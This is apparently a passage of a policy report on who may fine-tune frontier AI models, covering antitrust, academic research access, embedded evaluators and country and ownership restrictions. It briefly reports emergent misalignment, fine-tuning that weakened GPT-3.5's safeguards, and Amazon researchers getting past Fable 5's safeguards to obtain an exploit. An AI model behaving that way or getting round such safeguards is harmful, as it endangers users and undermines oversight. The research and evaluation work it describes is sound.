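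The proposal doesn't mention fine-tuning, and how it would apply depends on whose treatment the law compares. If it required only equal treatment of outside customers, the developer in the invented case would have to admit both the law firm and the start-up, or neither. The three leading developers could meet that duty for their best models by continuing to offer no public fine-tuning. If the law also required developers to treat rivals as they treat their own applications, a developer that trained its best model for its own legal software would have to let competitors train it too. That would change the market much more, and much would depend on the meaning of "unjust", since a developer would need room to refuse dangerous training jobs.

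Goldstein and Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2026) that governments should leave the AI market alone for now. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than two. AI seems to fit this definition because training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap. If training a model costs $1 billion, two firms that each train one will spend $2 billion to serve customers that one firm could have served with a single model.

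Goldstein and Salib reply that the second firm can match the best model about six months later at a fraction of the cost, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when its v3 model caught up with GPT-4o. They also argue that having more users no longer gives the leader a lasting advantage, because progress now depends less on collecting human data and more on building virtual environments in which models learn by trial and error. They add that some market power can be useful, because the hope of temporary high profits motivates firms to invest in innovation.

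These arguments make a lasting monopoly over models less likely, but they don't answer the Brookings article's main concern. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out vertical integration, in which one company sells both the model and applications built on it. Even if several model makers compete hard, each could still have a reason to hinder applications that compete with its own. Six months can also be a long time for a start-up whose rival builds on the newest model, particularly in long or scientific tasks, where a single generation of models has recently made a very large difference.

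The Cursor dispute supports Goldstein and Salib's view that customers can often switch, so it does little to justify regulating every model maker like a railroad. It is easier to defend a narrower rule that bars developers from refusing or cutting off customers for competing with them. Developers could still refuse dangerous customers, though a regulator would have to work out the real reason for each refusal.

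### How to measure foreclosure

Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier uses its control of an input to weaken its competitors in another market. The supplier can do this without refusing to sell to them. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) think AI companies are more likely to give rivals slower service, more errors or fewer features while charging everyone the same listed price.

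An investigation would require three conditions: the provider's customers would find switching costly, the provider competes with them, and it can give them worse service. An auditor would then send the same kinds of request through the provider's own product and through a rival's, from the same region and under the same contract level. The auditor would compare how often the provider turned requests away and how slow the slowest responses were, measured for example by the delay that only 5% of requests exceed. A gap of more than 15% that lasted through a rolling seven-day period would call for an explanation. The explanation might be innocent, because the provider's own product may run closer to the model. When a model chooses which outside tools to use, the auditor would also check whether it picks the provider's own tools more often than their quality justifies.

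All of these tests measure use. For fine-tuning, an investigator could compare how recent a model competitors and other applicants may train, how long they wait, and how often the developer approves them. Suppose 40 applicants have similar security and projects, and 20 of them compete with the developer. If the developer approved 16 of the 20 non-competitors but only 6 of the competitors, it would need to explain the large difference. Outsiders can't make this comparison today because only the developer has the applications.

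An investigator could also calculate whether a refusal is profitable. In Qian and colleagues' model, a provider gains by selling to both rivals, but the model doesn't cover a provider with a competing product of its own. Suppose the legal start-up spends $2 million a year with the developer, which keeps 40 cents of each dollar after computing costs. If the refusal drives the start-up to another supplier, the developer loses $800,000 a year. Suppose also that the start-up's software gets worse and 100 of its clients leave. If each client that moves to the developer's software brings in $20,000 a year in profit, the developer breaks even when 40 of them move. If 60 move, it makes $1.2 million and comes out $400,000 ahead, and all of that gain comes from weakening a competitor. A developer with no legal software of its own would only lose the $800,000, so its refusal is less suspicious.

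### If developers agree on whom to admit

The law is much stricter when competitors act together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that any of the firms is a monopolist. The EU has a similar ban in Article 101 of the same treaty. The difference matters to a start-up because it can apply elsewhere if one developer refuses it, but it can't get a frontier model if every developer refuses it under a shared list.

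There is no public evidence of such an agreement on customization. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold public fine-tuning of their best models, but similar behavior doesn't prove an agreement, and their known reasons differ.

Chatbot subscribers made a related allegation in a lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, not who may use or customize a model, and its claim is only an allegation. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, so the industry was aware of the legal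 risk.

A safety motive might not protect developers under competition law if they share a list of which customers to accept. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low-priced engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers would find it easier to defend warning each other about a particular attacker with stolen credentials than jointly deciding which companies may train models.

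Shared security checks fall somewhere in between. A small firm would save a lot if every developer accepted the same certificate. The scheme would be fairly easy to defend if any firm could apply and each developer still made its own decision. But if developers also shared their refusals, one company's mistake, or its wish to keep out a competitor, could shut a firm out everywhere.

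## What does restricted fine-tuning cost academic research?

Academic researchers can do most of their fine-tuning on open-weight models, so restrictions on closed models block only a small part of their work. But that part includes experiments on how training changes the commercial models people use, which are hard to do without fine-tuning access to those models. Some of the best evidence for restricting fine-tuning came from such experiments, which researchers ran while OpenAI's fine-tuning service was open to everyone.

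### What researchers do with open and closed models

The most detailed evidence comes from Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, they examined how researchers had used eight families of open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's older GPT-2. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 and found that 258 used a model in a way that required access to its weights.

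They then reviewed 195 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3, both closed models. Of these, 129 used the models, all by prompting and none by fine-tuning. A separate search found eight papers that had fine-tuned a closed model, and all eight had trained versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service.

Fine-tuning was the most common use of the open models, with 174 of the 258 papers doing it. Most of those 174 projects couldn't have used OpenAI's service instead. Some researchers had invented a new training method, which the service couldn't run. For example, a team from the University of Virginia and Princeton developed a simpler way to train models on human preferences and tested it on two open models. Others had more data than the service's limit of 512 megabytes. That is roughly 85 million English words, so the lack of control over the training method was probably the bigger obstacle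 for most groups.

An open model may be enough for a scientist who wants a specialized tool. Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry questions, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

### What the count leaves out

The study's design partly explains the contrast between the two samples. Miller and colleagues wanted to know what open weights make possible, so they left out papers that only prompted an open model. The 67% fine-tuning rate therefore applies to papers that needed weights, not to all research with open models. The closed-model sample had no such filter, which makes its complete lack of fine-tuning more informative.

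Researchers who didn't fine-tune models may still have wanted to. Highly cited papers tend to be older, so most of the GPT-4 researchers in the sample were probably working before OpenAI allowed fine-tuning of its flagship model, and Anthropic never allowed it for its own.

Even where a service existed, its limits may have discouraged researchers. A customer of OpenAI's service could adjust a handful of settings and see three measures of progress, but couldn't see what was changing inside the model. One team that trained GPT-3.5 for the bar exam said that OpenAI's documentation limited its ability to interpret the settings. Another, which trained GPT-3.5 to plan routes for self-driving cars, couldn't find out how long the model took to answer, so it couldn't tell whether the model was fast enough for a real car. OpenAI also changed the service twice during the CSET project, once halving the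 one-gigabyte data limit. A doctoral student planning three years of work has good reason to avoid a tool that can change like this.

Eight papers is a minimum. The count comes from a search for papers about GPT-3 and fine-tuning, plus any examples found during the main review, so it could easily have missed work on other closed models. However, OpenAI later added preference tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning, so some of the projects that needed open weights in 2023 could have used OpenAI's service in 2025.

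The study also can't show how much universities in particular depend on open models. Researchers at educational institutions wrote or co-wrote 87% of the papers that needed weights, but academics publish more of their work than companies do, and company researchers contributed to half of the papers.

### Projects that researchers gave up

A count of published papers leaves out the projects that researchers abandoned. Earlier interviews by Bucknall and Trager help fill this gap. AI researchers told them that access strongly influenced which projects they chose, and that they had dropped some lines of research because they couldn't get sufficient access to suitable models. The problem was worst for people studying behavior that only the most capable models show, because they couldn't use smaller models instead.

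The interviews also suggest that the loss depends on the type of research. Most tests of what a model can do, or how safely it behaves, needed only prompting, although the researchers preferred to fine-tune the model for the test first. Research into how a model works needed far more access than a fine-tuning service provides, because it involves inspecting and changing the model's internals. Fine-tuning access matters most for research on how training changes behavior.

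These interviews took place in 2023 and covered every kind of access, so we can't use them to estimate how many projects were lost for lack of fine-tuning alone. But they make it harder to treat the eight papers as a measure of demand.

### Findings that depended on a trainable product

One of the eight papers demonstrated the "reversal curse". The researchers trained GPT-3 and an early open-weight Llama model on made-up facts of the form "A is B" and found that neither could reliably work out that B is A. They couldn't have tested this by prompting, because a prompt puts the fact in front of the model instead of storing it in the weights. OpenAI's service was adequate because the training needed only 3,600 examples.

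Another of the eight showed that fine-tuning could weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Developers and regulators now rely on such results to argue for caution about fine-tuning. If OpenAI had limited fine-tuning to a few trusted companies from the start, academics might not have been able to show that the problem affected a commercial product.

A later example is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the resulting model also gave harmful advice and hostile answers on subjects unrelated to code. The effect appeared in several models, most strongly in GPT-4o and an open-weight model from the Qwen family. This was a warning to developers and their customers that narrow training can change a model's behavior on subjects far from its training data.

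Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat these experiments exactly. OpenAI has retired the old GPT-3 models and stopped training jobs on GPT-4o, and an academic group that never used its fine-tuning service has had no access since May. Researchers can still try the experiments on an open-weight model or on Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a result appears again, it is more general than the first experiment could show. If it doesn't, nobody can tell whether the original finding was wrong or the models differ.

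Safety screening is another obstacle, because a researcher studying how harmful training affects a model has to submit the kind of data that screening is meant to reject. For this reason, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists "unfiltered fine-tuning" as a distinct kind of access for outside evaluators. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's refusals hide, which gives a better estimate of the most harm the model could do. It is especially useful for testing models that customers can train, since customers' versions may behave differently from the developer's.

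Access to unfiltered training would help an attacker as well as a researcher, and so would the researcher's data and notes if someone stole them. This is a good safety argument for vetting researchers who need that access, but the argument is much weaker for vetting a linguist who wants to teach a model a rare language.

### The 2026 debate on outside access

By mid-2026, leading AI companies were using models internally that most outsiders couldn't get, and outside safety researchers disagreed about what access to demand. Some argued that the priority should be models as strong as the ones employees use, mainly to speed up their own research. They worried most that companies would keep their best models private or release them months late. Fine-tuning came last among their five concerns, after safeguards and cost. They reasoned that a company has already trained its internal models to be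 good at research, and that this ability would carry over to outsiders' projects, so further training would add little.

Others replied that studying a model is different from using one. To study one, they wanted fine-tuning services and tools for inspecting its internals, and they considered this access about as important as access to stronger research assistants.

Both sides are probably right about their own work. A policy researcher who wants help reading 500 documents loses little without fine-tuning. But someone who wants to know whether emergent misalignment occurs in Claude Fable 5.2 has to train that model. Free prompts, or even the strongest internal model as an assistant, would not answer the question.

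Some participants expected fine-tuning access to become easier to grant. As models grow more powerful, companies will want training tools that stay safe even if an employee misuses them, and the same tools would make it safer to admit outsiders. On this view, the overall risk wouldn't rise much if the outsiders numbered, say, a fifth of the employees with access. The argument's weak point is that employees have more to lose than visiting students, and companies can supervise employees more closely.

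People also disagreed about whether outside groups should prepare by improving their security. A security certificate could help a group apply, but the requirements may change before the group can use it. For Project Glasswing, which offered early use of its Mythos models, Anthropic selected organizations whose software was critical to many people. A university group wouldn't have met that test, even with perfect security. Glasswing covered the use of models, not their customization, but a group preparing for a customization program would face the same uncertainty.

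### Does dependence discourage criticism?

A researcher whose next project depends on a company's permission has a reason not to offend it. In the same debate, some people were alarmed that safety evaluators might not say publicly whether they could use Claude Fable 5 without its limits on AI research. Others thought silence was reasonable, partly because publicity could bring the companies more requests. Those limits applied to using the model, but vetted-only fine-tuning would create the same dependence, and probably a stronger one. A researcher who loses access to one chatbot can switch to another, but losing the only trainable version of a strong model may end the whole project.

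No one has publicly proven that an evaluator softened a finding to keep its access, but self-censorship would be hard to detect, so the lack of proof isn't very reassuring. Access through a publicly available service reduces the problem, because the company hasn't granted the researcher a special favor that it could withdraw. For example, the researchers who exposed the weakness in GPT-3.5's safeguards used a product that anyone could buy.

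### Research APIs, free accounts and safe harbors

Suppose a professor and three doctoral students want to test whether training on a narrow task changes a leading developer's newest model in unexpected ways. They need to fine-tune the model, keep access to the same version for a year or two, and publish what they find.

The research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed in 2023 fits them best. It would offer at least supervised fine-tuning, with more information about how the training works. It would also keep old versions available after new releases and let researchers compare related models that differ in size or training. The developer would keep the weights. Access could be limited to "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects", so the group might still face vetting, and its access would depend on who defined those terms.

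In 2023 OpenAI gave some university researchers, including Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang, access to GPT-4 fine-tuning while it was still experimental. A developer can therefore let academics fine-tune its flagship model without opening it to everyone. However, established professors with a record of work on AI safety are much more likely to be invited than an unknown group at a small university.

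Large access programs reach more people but offer less. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models. This could save our group a lot of money on coding and analysis, but it only covers using the models, not fine-tuning them, so the group still couldn't run its experiment.

A safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for breaking its usage rules during good-faith safety research. It would protect a researcher who submits harmful training data to test a developer's screening. Unlike free accounts, it would also make criticism less risky. But it only protects people who already have access. A safe harbor at Google could help someone testing Gemini 3.8 Flash, but one at Anthropic wouldn't let researchers train Claude.

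### A few evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting selected outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others.

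METR's access could in principle include fine-tuning, since employees can sometimes train models, but there is no public confirmation that it does. METR's first major report under the arrangement was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question that doesn't require training a model.

OpenAI followed on November 16 by announcing four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list of what they may receive, which includes saved versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. The list is generous but doesn't include permission to fine-tune a model. METR may run experiments to draw out hidden behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the terms describe its access to the models as sampling,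 or prompting.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many records from earlier tests. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The terms don't provide for training a model, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

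These arrangements are still valuable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise earlier, while the company is training it or using it internally. Outsiders can't study those dangers through a public API, even one that includes fine-tuning. But evaluators who check a company's safety claims do a different job from academics who choose their own questions and publish methods that others can repeat.

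### Who controls what the evaluators publish

The publication terms show how much the two jobs differ. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. This is much better than a secret review, but readers can't check the conclusions.

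OpenAI decides which Transluce staff can take part, can request redactions, and bars them from publishing results about unreleased models. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI turned down, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It takes no payment from OpenAI. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and can also publicly describe the limits of its work. These rights make it harder for OpenAI to hide a refusal, which partly answers the worry about dependence.

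Funding can also create dependence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations, although Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

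A developer can also refuse access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. That decision was only about using the model, and an academic group asking to train it would have even less leverage.

### Could an ordinary university group qualify?

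Our professor and students might well have the expertise and independence that Anthropic looks for in evaluators, but they would find the practical demands harder to meet. Apollo Research can send six people to work at OpenAI for four months, but the professor has to teach, and the students need results they can publish in full. Companies also have limited staff to supervise visitors, so they will probably keep choosing a few well-known organizations.

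| Arrangement | Does it include fine-tuning? | Could the group take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Research API (proposed) | Yes | Yes, if the developer trusts it and considers the project relevant |
| OpenAI's free ChatGPT access for academics | No, use only | Probably |
| Safe harbor (proposed) | Only where the developer already offers it | Yes |
| METR's access at Anthropic | Not publicly confirmed | Very unlikely |
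| OpenAI's four assessors | Not in the published terms | Very unlikely |

Admitting more groups with less access may be better for some kinds of research. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well an auditor does with different amounts of access to a model, numbers of queries and computing power. They simulated three kinds of audit: two of small classifiers, and one that tested lie detection on four open-weight language models. In the fairness audit, extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer that falsifies its model's answers. In the lie detection audit, access to a single internal layer provided most of the benefit.

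A university group could therefore make up for limited access in some audits if it had enough queries and computing power. However, the experiments didn't include fine-tuning, and more queries seem unlikely to replace it in studies of how training changes a model. For example, no number of prompts to the original GPT-4o would have revealed how it behaved after it was fine-tuned to write insecure code.

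OpenAI could cheaply reduce part of the loss by keeping GPT-4.1 open to fine-tuning for university accounts after January. It let any paying customer fine-tune that model until May, so it would struggle to argue that academics are too dangerous to admit. OpenAI would have to pay for some computing power and staff, and researchers would keep one stable commercial model for checking one another's results. They still couldn't study how fine-tuning changes GPT-6.2 Astra without a research API or a developer willing to run the experiment for them.

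## What happens to organizations in unsupported countries?

Even a research API wouldn't help a university in a country that the developer doesn't serve. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the places where customers may use their models, and an organization anywhere else is excluded before anyone reviews its project or its security. Nearly all the evidence about these rules is about using models, not customizing them, but the rules restrict customization too, because a customer needs permission to use a developer's service before it can train a model there.

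### OpenAI's identity check

In April 2025 OpenAI began to require verification from organizations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), someone at the organization had to show a government ID from an API-supported country. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, which makes a ban harder to evade.

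OpenAI has since tightened the rule. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, it had dropped the 90-day period and a person could verify only one account or organization. The applicant photographs an original document, such as a passport, driver's license or residence permit, and may have to add a selfie. OpenAI may also check the business itself, including its registration, address and intended use of the models. Verification has no stated minimum spend, although some features separately require a certain usage level or budget. An applicant who fails keeps any existing access, but OpenAI won't manually override the result or explain it in detail.

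When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini in May 2025, it limited the service to "verified organizations", according to its *Fine-tuning updates*. Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, launched at the same time, was open to every paying API customer, Chris McKay reported in Maginative. The o4-mini service was therefore not fully self-serve, but the check was light for people with the right documents. A researcher who described the process in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* uploaded pictures of an ID and a face and got access immediately. One developer who replied to OpenAI's announcement refused to provide a government ID because the risk seemed "a smidge too high".

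The check makes little difference to customization at OpenAI now, because the company closed its fine-tuning platform to newcomers in May 2026.

### Four grounds for refusal

People often treat at least four separate rules about "banned countries" as one, but an applicant can pass three of them and fail another.

| Ground | What matters | Who sets the rule | Someone it would exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
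| Location | Where the customer uses the service | The developer | A clinic in Havana |
| Nationality | An individual's citizenship | The US government, in June 2026 | A French engineer living in California |
| Ownership | Who controls the organization | Anthropic | A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore |
| Sanctions and export law | Whether the law forbids the supply | Governments | A sanctioned bank, wherever it operates |

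In June 2026, OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* covered most of the world, including Pakistan, Afghanistan and Yemen, but not Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela. In April, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* also listed Pakistan but omitted 13 countries that OpenAI served, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Sudan. Anthropic's list was for its app and OpenAI's for its API, but both companies are American, so US law alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The lists also change. Claude was available in Ethiopia by May, according to Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026), and developers there had been relying on workarounds such as VPNs.

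OpenAI's check depends on which country issued a person's document, which may differ from their country of citizenship. OpenAI also wants an ID from "your country's government", so it's unclear whether a Russian living in Berlin could pass with a German residence permit. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether a Russian ID was disqualifying wherever the holder lived. Someone replied that Persona, the company that runs the checks, said very little about which countries it supported or why.

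Anthropic's updated policy, in force since November 12, 2026, ties eligibility to location and ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Yet Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who lost their accounts after showing Russian documents. Chinese passport holders described different outcomes, and some kept their access. Anthropic can ask for ID after someone connects from an unsupported place, so it may have been reacting to the connection rather than the passport. Jin's *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (2026) reported in October that users were also losing accounts over VPNs, which hide a user's location. These reports all concern people using Claude rather than training it.

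In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving organizations controlled by owners in unsupported countries, wherever the organizations operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies had been getting around its country rules through foreign subsidiaries. A lawyer quoted in the Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called the policy the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

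The ban covers any firm in which companies headquartered in unsupported regions own more than 50%, directly or indirectly. That threshold is only one example of control. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 80% of a start-up in Singapore. The Chinese company's indirect stake in the start-up is 60% of 80%, or 48%, which is under the threshold. But it controls the start-up through the holding company, so Anthropic could still refuse to serve the start-up.

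One of Anthropic's reasons was security, because governments such as China's can force companies to share data or help intelligence services. The other was at least partly commercial, because those companies could also use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American ones.

Sanctions and export law bind the developer whatever its own policy, and they also limit whom its customers can serve. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from providing access to people or countries where US law prohibits it. A French company that builds a product on Claude therefore has to keep sanctioned users out of it.

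### The June 2026 export order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

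The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

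Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was complying but disagreed, and argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a transparent process set out in law.

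Anthropic then tested how much the bypass had added. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models could check it. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless coding requests more often.

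On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, while foreign partners had to wait. After a review, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

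### What such an order would do to a customized model

Anthropic had no public fine-tuning for either model, so the order concerned their use. The consequences would have been worse for a foreign firm that had trained its own version. For example, if a software company in Lyon had fine-tuned an American developer's model to read French medical records, an export order covering the base model would almost certainly stop the tuned version too, because it runs on the developer's machines.

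A competitor that only prompts the model could switch to an older one and rewrite its instructions within days. The Lyon company couldn't transfer its training, so it would have to train another model, if it could find one that was good enough and open to training. Under terms like Anthropic's, it would also have no claim for its losses, because Anthropic may suspend a service that the law prohibits and accepts no liability for doing so. If the product earned €10,000 a day, a 19-day suspension would cost the company €190,000.

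American firms would have a problem as well. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States is called a "deemed export." An Indian citizen who runs a Chicago company's training jobs would have to stop. In a bespoke project, the developer would also have to take its own foreign staff off the work.

Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every tool that calls a frontier model, directly or indirectly, and to know what would replace it. A company with a tuned model should also keep its training examples, graders and test questions on its own systems and try them on a second model before it has to switch. This roughly doubles some of the work. The risk of a sudden cutoff gives a foreign company reason to hesitate over deep customization, even when a developer offers it.

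### A laboratory in Minsk

Suppose a public-health laboratory in Minsk tracks drug-resistant tuberculosis and wants to fine-tune a model to sort Russian-language case reports by type of resistance. Neither the laboratory nor its staff are under sanctions.

The laboratory would fail on location first, because Belarus was on neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's list of supported countries. Buying through a cloud company wouldn't help it get Claude. In March 2026 Microsoft excluded Belarus and Russia from its Claude offer, and listed fine-tuning of Claude Haiku 4.5 as unavailable to anyone. OpenAI's business check can cover an organization's activities and purpose, but the laboratory would be rejected before it could describe them.

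One of the laboratory's scientists has a Polish passport, which would satisfy a document check, but the laboratory would still be using the service from Belarus. Hiding that with a VPN would break the rules, and the laboratory could lose its account and any model it had trained on the service.

So it opens an office in Vilnius, Lithuania, with Lithuanian staff. The office meets the location and identity requirements but fails Anthropic's ownership rule, because Minsk controls it. OpenAI has announced no equivalent rule, though its compliance screening might exclude the office too. Even if OpenAI accepted the office, the office couldn't let the doctors in Minsk use the model, since OpenAI may also block accounts that offer access outside its supported countries. OpenAI is also closing similar loopholes. From November 20, 2026, it screens outside services that give their users direct access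 to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

The laboratory's most workable plan is probably to partner with an independent Lithuanian university, which would do the training and send back finished analyses. The laboratory would need a willing partner and permission to move patients' data across a border. Even then, OpenAI's fine-tuning is closed to newcomers, so the university would be training something like Gemini 3.8 Flash. The laboratory might well prefer to download a Chinese open-weight model and train it in Minsk.

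### Objections from outside the United States

Pakistan was on both companies' lists of supported countries in spring 2026, yet one of the clearest objections comes from a Pakistani group, the Digital Rights Foundation. Its *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) responds to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI offered only to selected "trusted" users. The group asked who defines a "legitimate" user and how researchers outside Western institutions would get fair treatment. The case was about using a model, but the questions apply at least as well to a trusted-customer tier for training one. Adding countries to the list wouldn't help a biologist in Lahore who already lives in a supported country and holds an acceptable passport, but works at an institution unknown to the companies in San Francisco.

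In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but raises concerns about accountability: who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse those excluded have. She points out that the June order let the United States cut off its allies overnight. She expects other countries to respond by building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, and cites efforts in Britain, Latin America and Southeast Asia, though she admits these may not bring real independence. A ministry choosing a supplier for ten years of health software should still take the June order into account.

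The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that selective access is the likely future, for three reasons. Developers will restrict strong models to prevent misuse and to stop competitors from training on their answers. Computing power is scarce, so serving one customer leaves less for others. And once the US government has a say over access, it may use that as leverage in trade or other disputes. Cheaper computing won't solve this, he argues, because the newest model will stay expensive even as the price of last year's falls.

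The June order bore out Leicht's warning about Washington within weeks. His broader forecast looks too gloomy so far, at least about using the models, since Fable 5 came back worldwide and ordinary customers in supported countries can now pay to prompt its successor, Fable 5.2. But his picture of a privileged circle is too optimistic about customizing the best models, because no outside customer is publicly known to have that access.

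His main remedy is for a country to offer American companies cheap energy for data centers in return for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier models. A company that broke the guarantee would lose power to an expensive data center. This could work for a rich ally with energy to spare, but a contract can't override an export order, and Belarus or Sudan has little chance of such a deal. A government that negotiates one should explicitly ask for training access, because otherwise the guarantee would probably cover only prompting.

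### Can developers check applicants everywhere?

Developers can reasonably reply that an identity check depends on reliable records, and a company in California may be unable to tell a real Belarusian business registration from a forged one. It also can't easily sue a customer in Minsk for breaking its terms, or expect the local police to help. A hostile government misusing the model could issue genuine passports under false identities. Anthropic couldn't even sort its existing customers by nationality on the evening of June 12.

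Weak records can't be the main reason for the current lists, though. OpenAI serves Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, where business records are unlikely to be better than in Belarus. A lack of legal remedies also matters less for fine-tuning through an API than it first appears. The developer keeps the weights, so it can enforce its terms by deleting the tuned model, without going to court abroad.

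Refusing a whole country is also most effective against the organizations there is least reason to refuse. A public laboratory will usually obey the rules, but a state intelligence service can get around them with a front company and someone else's passport. Anthropic said it introduced its ownership rule because companies from restricted regions kept gaining access.

### Is nationality a good guide to risk?

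The June order is evidence against using nationality as a test. The Amazon researchers found a weakness in the model's filters that an American criminal could exploit as easily as a foreign one, yet the order excluded British hospital staff and some of the people at Anthropic who could help fix the problem.

A passport is a weak filter even if risk varies by country, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100,000 people apply to train a model, and 2,000 of them hold one country's passport. If 1 in 100 of those 2,000 intends harm, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the others, there are 20 harmful applicants from that country and 98 from everywhere else. Refusing everyone with that passport stops 20 of the 118, or 17%, and turns away 1,980 honest people, or 99 for each harmful one. The individual check in the earlier invented example stopped 90% and turned away about 55 honest applicants for each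 harmful one. If half of the 20 get another passport, the ban turns away 198 honest people for each harmful applicant it stops.

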